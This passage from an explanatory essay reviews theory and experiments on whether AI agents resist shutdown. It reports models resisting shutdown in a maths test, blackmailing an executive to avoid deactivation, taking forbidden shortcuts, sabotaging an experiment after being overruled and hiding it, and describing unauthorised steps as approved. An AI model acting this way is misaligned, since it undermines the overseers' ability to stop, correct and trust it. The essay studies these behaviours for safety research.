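That threshold depends on how unsure the assistant is. Suppose it has learned more about the firm and now thinks the move is good with probability 0.99. Going ahead is then worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so going ahead is better once the manager's error rate exceeds about 2%. An assistant that was certain the move was good would gain nothing by waiting, even for a perfect manager. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves similarly that the robot never disables the switch when the human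 is fully rational. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty isn't always enough.

Overriding a manager who errs often may be what the firm would want, if the assistant's beliefs are accurate. The usual analysis assumes they are. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's uncertainty as if the action's value were drawn from a probability distribution that both players know. But a trained system could be overconfident. Suppose a move gains 10 if it is good and loses 20 if it is bad, and the manager errs 10% of the time. The assistant is 99% sure the move is good, so it expects to gain 9.7 and goes ahead. If the true odds are even, the expected value of going ahead is −5, while waiting for the manager's decision would have been worth 3.5.

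Much of the later discussion is about the human's rationality. Sven Neth's "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" (2025) also questions whether an agent would value learning what people prefer, and whether it would be certain to learn this from what they do. But the theorem depends most on the premise that the robot already wants what the human wants, and developers don't know how to make sure that training produces such a robot.

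### Thornley's theorem about a shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley does not assume that the agent has a helpful goal. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Its choice changes only the chance that the button gets pressed, and pressing the button shuts the agent down at once.

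His first theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions. He uses "lottery" to mean a set of possible futures and the probabilities the agent gives them.

1. Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would get or choose next, and judges its present options by those predictions.
3. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
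4. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
5. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

Thornley also assumes that the agent never picks an action when it prefers another available one. So an agent that would rather keep running will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that would rather be off will try to get it pressed.

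Most of the proof shows that only the chance of shutdown matters to the agent. By the third and fourth conditions, if the agent is running, it is indifferent to whether it tampered with the button, and the same is true if it is off. Actions therefore differ only in how likely they are to leave the agent running. By the sixth condition, an agent that prefers running favors the action most likely to keep it running.

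Numbers make the theorem easier to follow, though it doesn't require them. Suppose the assistant values running at 10 and being off at 4. The chance of shutdown is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, but it can lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. The last column uses a lower value for running.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected value if running is worth 10 | Expected value if running is worth 2 |
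|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Try to prevent pressing | 0.1 | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Try to cause pressing | 0.9 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

With running worth 10, resisting raises the expected value from 7 to 9.4.

Thornley's second theorem shows why it is hard to design an agent that doesn't mind whether it is shut down. The theorem adds a condition called completeness, which means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can have a short life or a long one and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with four, it must prefer a long life with five facts to that short life.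 Thornley shows that it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the others, it prefers one life to the other and will often have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to avoid shutdown. Patience here means a willingness to give up something now for more later. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that a final step in which it discovers nothing is worth nothing to it. Then it would rather discover no facts today, avoid shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow than discover 50 today and be shut down. This agent would interfere with the shutdown button even if doing so took up all of today's working time. Developers want patient agents for long projects.

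### What a request to stop tells the agent

Thorstad objects that Thornley's agent is only deciding whether it would like to keep running, and nobody has asked it to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which likes to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. A request changes what the dog prefers, and the theorem describes only what the agent prefers without a request.

A request changes two things. First, it is information. People don't usually ask a working system to stop for no reason, so an agent that receives a request should take more seriously the possibility that carrying on would go badly. Suppose the assistant valued running at 10 because it ignored the risk of a disaster worth −70. If the manager's message raises its estimate of that risk to 10%, running is worth only

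$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-70) = 2.$$

Being off is still worth 4, so the choice reverses, and the assistant should now try to get the button pressed (last column of the table). Thornley's theorem still holds, since he proves that an agent that prefers to be off will seek shutdown, but it no longer supports a prediction of resistance. The off-switch game relies on the same mechanism, because the robot learns something about the value of its action from the human's decision.

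Whether the assistant resists depends on how far it updates. With these numbers, it resists unless it puts the risk at 7.5% or more. An assistant that thinks the manager is confused might raise its estimate only to 3%, and one that gives no weight to the disaster wouldn't change its mind at all.

Thorstad's other change concerns the third condition. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between tampering with the button after a request and leaving it alone, even if everything that follows is the same. Such an agent violates the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

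Thornley's paper came out two years before this objection and doesn't answer it directly, but he gives a reason not to count on an agent of this kind. He agrees that an agent that always did what people want would shut down on request. However, he thinks such agents could be hard to make, because human preferences are complicated and even the engineers who train AI systems have little idea what goes on inside them.

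He also considers training an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Like the aversion to an off switch in the last section, this dislike might be too narrow and leave the agent free to make threats or build a decoy button. Developers could train against each method they thought of and still not know whether the agent had a general aversion or a list of specific ones, or whether the aversion was strong enough.

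Thorstad replies that "won't always do what we want" is a much weaker claim than "will cause a catastrophe after being emphatically warned not to". He writes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, but it won't eat him.

Thornley and Thorstad are partly answering different questions. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will leave the button alone, and nobody can currently provide it, which is enough for his purpose. Thorstad wants to know whether the theorem makes a catastrophe likely, and it doesn't. A company installing the billing assistant could agree with both of them, since it would have neither proof that the assistant will resist shutdown on Friday nor a guarantee that it won't.

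Thornley recommends that designers go through the theorems' conditions and ask which one a useful agent could do without, since any agent that reliably leaves the button alone has to break at least one. An agent that didn't think even one step ahead would be useless, and he sees more promise in dropping completeness. Someone torn between two jobs in different cities usually stays torn when one employer adds £10 to the salary, which shows that they weren't exactly indifferent. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent could have such gaps between lives of different lengths.

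Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have tried this in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can make the game longer by moving onto a button. As Thorstad describes the work, they trained agents to choose at random between the available lengths and to collect as many coins as possible within each. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that if a game lasts two moves, or five with the button, such an agent picks the short game about half the time, however many more coins the long one offers. A billing assistant built this way probably wouldn't resist being shut down on Friday, but it might also do nothing about a fault that was going to crash it on Tuesday.

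### Counting by swapping rewards

Thornley leaves open what the agent wants. Other researchers have tried to prove more by considering all the goals an agent could have. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, with a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward over time. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones.

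The core of the argument is that swapping rewards changes which outcome is optimal. Suppose the billing assistant will end up permanently in one of four conditions: off, or working on billing, payroll or stock records. These have the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. If "off" has the 4, shutting down is optimal. Swapping only the rewards of "off" and "payroll" makes working on payroll optimal. The same can be done with billing and with stock records, so for every arrangement in which shutdown is optimal, there are three in which staying on is optimal. "Off" has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible arrangements.

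With $n$ alternatives to being off, the share of arrangements that favour shutdown is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Three alternatives give 25%, nine give 10%, and 99 give 1%.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result, which covers states that aren't permanent and can lead to others. In one of their examples, which Thorstad works through, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't come back from any of them. The room on the right has two further states that the agent can stay in or move between. The room on the left is similar, except that the agent can't stay in one of its states. Any pattern of visits that is possible on the left is also possible on the right, once the states are relabelled. Shutdown allows only one pattern, staying off for ever, and each room has a matching pattern in which the agent stays in one state for ever. So at least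 as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the right-hand room as favour the left, and at least as many favour each room as favour shutdown.

Turner and colleagues connect this to power, which they define for a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, E\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent can collect starting from $s$ when its reward function is $R$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for already being in $s$. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and $E$ averages over reward functions. Power in this sense is how well placed an agent is, on average, to achieve whatever it might want. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek power to save the whales. Turner and colleagues also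 conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

In all of these results, optimal policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions, as Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains. This doesn't mean that most agents take it. Getting a probability from the count requires the indifference assumption, which treats the rearranged reward functions as equally likely. The probability depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose training makes the goal that favours shutdown ten times as likely as each goal that doesn't. With nine alternatives, the probability of a shutdown-favouring goal is then $10/19$, or about 53%, compared with 10% under equal odds. With 99 alternatives, it is about 9%.

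### Bringing training into the model

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to fill this gap in "Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents" (2023). In their model, as Thorstad describes it, developers train an agent with some true reward function, but the agent visits only some of the possible states. It learns a reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the states it has visited. Training does not constrain the learned rewards for the remaining states, and every reward function that fits the training is equally likely.

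The agent then finds itself in a new state, where one action shuts it down and others lead to more unvisited states. Some of these are recurrent, meaning the agent can always return to them. In any learned reward function that favours shutdown, the reward for being off can be swapped with the reward for a recurrent state. If the agent gives enough weight to future reward, shutting down is then no longer the best choice, because it can collect the large reward again and again. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped function fits the training just as well as the original. More recurrent states allow more swaps, and the probability that the agent favours shutdown can become as small as one likes.

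This is closer to the question about real systems, since the agent's goal comes from training. But the premise of equal probability now implies that training has no influence on how the agent acts in situations it hasn't met before. Thorstad gives the example of a person who comes across an unattended albino snake, having never seen one before. They could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. If they have learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, they will walk away, and the number of bad options hardly affects this. He thinks the same is true of current AI systems, which respond to features, such as theft, that new situations share with old ones. If so, a system that has learned to honour many kinds of stop request is more likely to honour a new kind.

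Systems do carry over what they learn, so the equal-probability premise is false as a description of training. But they sometimes carry over the wrong pattern, like the system that learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. A developer who relied on the theorem would overestimate how arbitrary behaviour in new situations is, but Thorstad's snake example might lead that developer to worry too little about it. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests. That worry is reasonable, but it comes from looking at how developers train systems, not from the theorem.

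### Dreamland, and Turner's own doubts

Thorstad raises another objection to counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent that enters can move freely between them but can never leave, and it can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. So either developers can remove the danger by adding more harmless states, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as much like being off. Thorstad has sympathy for the second answer, but notes that giving it means no longer counting states.

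The states of a working system plausibly differ in ways an agent might care about, while different numbers of sheep don't, so staying on probably leaves more options open to most agents than shutting down does. But this argument depends on an assumption about which differences trained agents care about, and that assumption is not part of the theorem.

Turner came to doubt that his result applies to trained systems. He and Prasad Tadepalli first extended it beyond optimal policies to a broad class of decision-makers whose goals can be changed by adjusting a setting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that "tend to" in the extended result still refers to a count over goals, not to any particular agent. In a 2022 essay, "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", Turner then argued that reward only strengthens whatever led a network to do well in training. The finished system need not want reward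 or work out which policy would earn the most. A theorem about optimal policies may therefore describe very few of the systems that training produces.

His doubt is less of a problem for Krakovna and Kramár's theorem, because they consider the goal the agent has learned, not the reward its developers used. But they still assume the agent has learned something like a reward function and acts to maximise it.

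### What follows if an agent's goals are random

In "Instrumental Divergence" (2025), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to work out which choices an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

The first of these is the least obvious. Suppose an agent can choose one of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and each of the four outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best option about 29% of the time, and each of the certain outcomes about 35%. The best of several options usually has a high value, and the coin toss is less likely to have one because its value is the average of two random values.

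Gallow doesn't find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and gathering resources, and he concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's fears only weakly. The third bias, towards keeping options open, would still support staying on wherever that leaves more choices, as it often does, since a running assistant can usually stop later. But, as Thorstad reports, Gallow denies that this bias leads to taking power from people. Disempowering them might even close off options, because there would be fewer agents left to deal with. An agent can also be biased towards keeping options open without being biased towards making it as certain as possible that they stay open.

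Christian Tarsney reaches a somewhat more worrying conclusion in "Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?" (2025). He also builds an abstract decision-theoretic model, and he thinks there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he doubts that the claim is much help in predicting what an agent will do, because often nobody can say which of its options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The billing assistant might be able to get either an administrator's password or the lasting trust of the finance director. The password is better for some goals and the director's trust for others, so the company can't predict which one the assistant will pursue just from knowing that it will seek power.

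The exception, according to Tarsney, is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled everything would have the password and would not need the director, so we can tell without knowing its goals that this option gives it more power. His model therefore predicts much more about such an agent, which is the case that worries people most, than about the assistants that companies use now.

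Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that assumptions about rational choice alone bias agents toward some choices, but that these biases are hard to turn into forecasts without knowing more about an agent's goals. Gallow emphasises how little follows for a typical choice, while Tarsney shows that more follows when an agent is close to extreme power. How worrying that is depends on how likely an AI system is to get that close, which neither model addresses.

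### What a model has to contain

Like all models, these leave a lot out. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask when an omission makes a model useless. To illustrate their method, they imagine that Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it gets there. A model can be badly wrong about many things and still help to settle this, but if it treats the Moon as fixed, even a rigorous calculation can't show whether Bob is right.

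They apply the method to an argument that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and they take no position on whether the argument is correct. A model that could test it would have to meet at least these conditions:

- The things people care about, such as harm, can't be basic labels. A model in which the agent chooses between actions called "help" and "harm" is no use.
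- The agent can change or take apart almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcome represents human extinction.
- There is some way around restrictions on the agent. The environment might contain other agents that it can influence, let it copy itself, place the restrictions where it can tamper with them, or work in ways that its designers don't know about.

The modellers must also have made a real attempt to represent the world accurately.

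The theorems about shutdown don't address extinction, so failing this list is not a flaw in them. But the same method works for the argument about Friday. A model that could test whether the billing assistant will resist would have to include what the assistant learns from the manager's request, the possibility that it finds a way to resist that nobody listed, and how training shaped its goals.

| Model | A request or decision carries information | The agent can find unlisted ways to resist | Goals come from training |
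|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Yes | No | No |
| Thornley | Only if someone adds it | No | No |
| Turner and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Krakovna and Kramár | No | No | In part |

Someone could build a model with all three, but Kovarik and colleagues add a further condition for proving anything with it. An outstanding team of experts must be able to find strategies for the agent and prove that they are close to optimal. Simple grid worlds and some forms of poker meet this condition, but the real world doesn't. Each feature that makes a model more informative also tends to make it harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model of extinction with everything it needs might be too complex for anyone to prove much about, in which case the danger could be real even though current scientific methods couldn't detect it.

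They hope researchers can split the question into smaller ones with manageable models. They add that a model too complicated for proofs can still be useful for experiments, although experiments that bear directly on extinction might require building the powerful systems people worry about.

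## Experiments on shutdown and on hidden goals

Experimenters can test how much weight an AI assistant gives to a request to stop, which no theorem can establish. At first, researchers mostly asked models questions. Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires and reported in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and that models with more training on human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown, as Davaripour (2026) recounts in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*.

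A model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it does when it can run a working command. Davaripour's own tests, on a very small model, have the same limit, because the model chose between "keep" and "stop" in simulated shutdowns and no process ever stopped. Davaripour also warns that a "keep" answer doesn't imply a desire to survive. Other experiments give the model tools and record what it does with them.

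### A shutdown notice in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the abilities and motivations of AI systems, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They published their paper in 2025 and revised it in 2026. Thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command each time to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a notice that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

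Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, which he doesn't find surprising. The models had instructions to do the maths, and no reason to think that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. In terms of the billing assistant's inequality, $(r-c)V > w$, the models had little reason to set $w$ above zero.

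The researchers then added instructions to accept the shutdown. A plain instruction cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. When they told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it resisted in 67%. When they added that this took priority over any other instruction, it resisted in 2%.

A few words lowered the rate at which Grok 4 resisted shutdown from 72% to 2%, even though the problems and the shutdown notice were the same. No single number therefore describes how strongly it resists shutdown.

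### Whether the instructions were clear

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected in July 2025 that it was unclear which of two instructions the models should follow. They built a similar test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each set-up. Their measure was stricter than Schlatter's, because a model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so let itself be shut down. A model that saved its answers first would fail.

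| Set-up | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown request arrives only after the maths is finished | 100% |

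OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three set-ups, over 500 runs each.

The last row is the most informative. Once the maths is done, staying on can't help with it, so $r$ equals $c$ and the left side of the inequality is zero. A model that also valued its own survival would still have had some reason to resist, but none of the three resisted. The fourth row supports the same conclusion, since the threat of deletion made no difference.

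Rajamanoharan and Nanda of DeepMind also read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting. In a third of the runs where Gemini was given no instruction and failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after a plain instruction, but the same possibility came up in 89% of them. The researchers compare this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game would probably treat the announcement as another puzzle.

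The Palisade team replied that they had never claimed the models had a drive to survive, and they agree that the models resist largely to finish the task. They added that a very similar instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than theirs. Anyone who searches long enough can find wording that removes a particular behaviour, but that doesn't show what the model will do under different wording. Palisade accepts that readers should also ask how long experimenters searched for a striking result, and says its own was roughly the second thing the team tried.

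People therefore disagree less about the models than about what the results imply. Some people who worry about instrumental convergence say they predicted that a system would resist shutdown to finish a task. They are right about the conditional claim. Russell's coffee robot has no survival instinct either, and it disables its off switch because being switched off would stop it from fetching the coffee.

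Nanda answers that it matters where the goal comes from. A model that takes its goal from the user's message is a powerful tool, and the user can add a sentence saying that stopping comes first. A model that carried its own goal from one conversation to the next would be far more worrying, because that sentence might not work. The maths test is decent evidence that the models tested took their goal from the user's message in that setting. But a user has to think of the sentence beforehand, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. They describe the danger as an ambiguous instruction leading to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

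### What Thorstad accepts and what he doesn't

Thorstad sets out the argument that people build on results like Schlatter's:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems probably will too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

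He expects little dispute about the first two and thinks the evidence is far too weak to support the third. Nothing harmful depended on the maths test. It was one study of one task, one of the thirteen models caused most of the trouble, and clearer instructions eliminated it in the models that DeepMind tested.

The point about one model is true only of the runs with an instruction to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, which a company could easily forget to include, three models resisted nearly every time. Palisade has also seen models resist in a physical environment, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, an interview with Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish. Thorstad's point about harm is the strongest. In the maths test, a model's only reason to stop is the instruction, so the test can't show what it would do if carrying on would hurt someone.

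### A model that threatens blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested whether 16 models from several companies would cause harm while working as email assistants in invented firms. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is going to shut it down at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

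The researchers built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so these figures don't show how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone. But devotion to a task doesn't easily explain the results of one variation, in which the researchers gave the model no explicit goal and told it that its replacement would have the same aims. By the inequality, the model should have had little reason to resist, since the work would go on without it. Most models blackmailed the executive anyway. Some wrote that they didn't believe the claim about the replacement, and some that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the behavior came from a wish to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

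The blackmail may also have come from fiction. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The character's willingness to injure a rival reveals little about the actor and doesn't predict how he will behave after the play. Similarly, a model trained to continue text may write a blackmail scene because that is the obvious next step in a story with an AI facing shutdown, a secret affair and a deadline.

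Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later found evidence for much the same explanation, reported in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think the company's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with hardly any examples of a model using tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained models on new documents about the character they wanted Claude to have and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

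The role-play explanation makes it less likely that these models have a lasting wish to survive. It is less reassuring about what they would do, because an assistant with access to the firm's email can send a real threat whether or not it is playing a part. If the billing assistant reads the manager's message and continues the story in which the machine fights back, the company has the same problem on Friday as it would if the assistant wanted to survive.

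Newer models do much better on this test. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that its models have had perfect scores since Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. They consider this sort of training risky because it improves the score without removing much of the misbehaviour, which makes the rest harder to detect.

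Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI turning down such temptations only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour, over three scenarios, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for turning them down, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, had a similar effect. Those conversations look nothing like the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to untested situations.

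### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Suppose the company puts the billing assistant on an isolated copy of its network and tells it to use any means to avoid being switched off. If the assistant succeeds, the company has learned about its capability, meaning what it is able to do, but not about its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model might try to prevent a shutdown and fail because it can't find the right command, or it might be able to prevent one and never try.

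Some researchers now test agents' tendency to scheme separately from their ability to do it. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests under what conditions agents scheme of their own accord, and whether they can carry out a scheme when given guidance. It also compares what the agents write in their reasoning with what they do, because an agent may consider a scheme and never act on it.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think much of the research on scheming has blurred this distinction. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could compose sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

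"Lessons from a Chimp" argues that research on scheming relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and exaggerates its results. In one anecdote, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In another study, researchers told models to underperform on a test and found that they did. That result can't show whether the models were hiding their abilities or following instructions.

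They also suggest a control for shutdown experiments, in which the experimenter tells a model to recommend one dessert, then tells it that another is better, and sees whether it wavers. If it does, the cause is a conflict between two instructions, and that may be all that happens when a model is told to finish the maths and to shut down. Nobody would take the dessert result as evidence of a threat to humanity. The comparison is fair for the maths test, and the DeepMind results support it. It works less well for blackmail, because nobody told the model to threaten anyone.

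A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers accepted much of this criticism, but replied that controls matter more for some purposes than for others. Studies of propensity especially need them, because it is easy to produce almost any tendency by instructing a model to have it. A study of capability may need only one success, if the behaviour is too sophisticated to happen by accident. Other studies look for failures in a company's safety training. If the company hopes that its model will never blackmail anyone, one case is enough to show that it will, however contrived the scenario. On this view the blackmail study succeeded, and it was presented from the start as unrepresentative of normal use.

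The same researcher defended words such as "believes" and "wants", arguing that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe a character's beliefs and desires. In the researcher's view, the helpful assistant is the character that matters most because users nearly always deal with it. This seems right for the company's assistant. But readers easily forget that the description applies to one character in one setting, and then they take "the model wanted to survive" as a claim about everything the model will ever do.

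### Ordinary work with a tempting shortcut

A study of propensity should therefore avoid pushing the model towards the bad behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven fairly dull office tasks. Each has an official procedure and a shortcut, which breaks the rules in most versions of the task. The instructions never mention the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit its analyses before a virtual machine shuts down, and could interfere with the shutdown. The others involve a ledger audit, a queue for computing time, a software release during maintenance, a training run that is about to be cut off, and notes for the next shift.

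Ten models each attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The paper gives most results as differences between conditions, so the counts below are calculated from those differences and the total.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
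| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, task described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with existential framing added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but no use for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The overall rate of 5.1% combines quite different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules permitted the shortcut. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, the models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. When the official route was blocked, they took the shortcut in 17.6% of runs.

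These results fit the billing assistant's inequality quite well. Blocking the official route lowers $c$, the chance of success without the shortcut, and the models took the shortcut far more often. Making the shortcut useless removes the gap between $r$ and $c$, and they almost stopped taking it. Describing the task as critical should raise $V$, but it had no effect. The official route was open in those runs, so $r$ and $c$ were about equal, and $V$ was multiplied by a gap close to zero. Testing the effect of $V$ would require a condition that both describes the task as critical and blocks the official route, and none of the eight conditions did both.

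Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases (66.3%). Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while the other eight models together took it in 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, although a model with a true rate of 1% would also have no cases in that many runs about 18% of the time.

Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, and only one of those three, the virtual machine task, involves a shutdown. The 5.1% figure is therefore not a rate of shutdown resistance. The researchers had other AI models review the records of all the cases, and three looked doubtful, all from the virtual machine task. In two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the official procedure and declined to interfere with the shutdown, but the automatic scoring had apparently counted a harmless command as tampering.

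In 74 of the other 83 cases, the agent tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the rules before it acted. When the team was 500 credits short, for example, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that finance would sort it out afterwards. A few agents even described an unauthorised step as approved. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't take this as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no sign of coherent planning against users. The agents behaved more like an employee who cuts corners under pressure than like Omohundro's chess robot.

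Clearer rules helped here too, but less than in the maths test. The researchers reran the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report problems, stating the particular rule in the instructions, and giving them an official way to record that they were stuck.

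In a 2026 study of scheming, Mia Hopman and colleagues also found low rates in realistic scenarios, but adding short instructions that encouraged the model to act independently made a large difference. Their percentages aren't comparable with the 5.1% because they counted only hidden pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, while *Instrumental Choices* also counts shortcuts taken openly. Both studies suggest, though, that current models rarely misbehave in these ways during ordinary work unless something pushes them to.

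Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, did the opposite and searched for situations in which models fail. In one simulation, a project leader at a laboratory has overruled an AI agent's ethical objection to a training experiment. They ran this 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised step once. The other ten models never did so in their 200 combined runs, but many of them interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

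Those are the two models that never took a shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*. A company would think them very obedient if it had read only that study, and rather wilful if it had read only this one. Both impressions could be accurate for the situation tested, since a model may leave another team's credits alone and still step in when it thinks an experiment is wrong. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed the scenario by repeatedly trying it on certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody has found a version of the scenario that would produce the behaviour.

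### When a model suspects a test

The models in all these experiments were trained on text that includes descriptions of similar tests. A model may therefore recognize that it is probably being tested, and this recognition, called evaluation awareness, can change the result.

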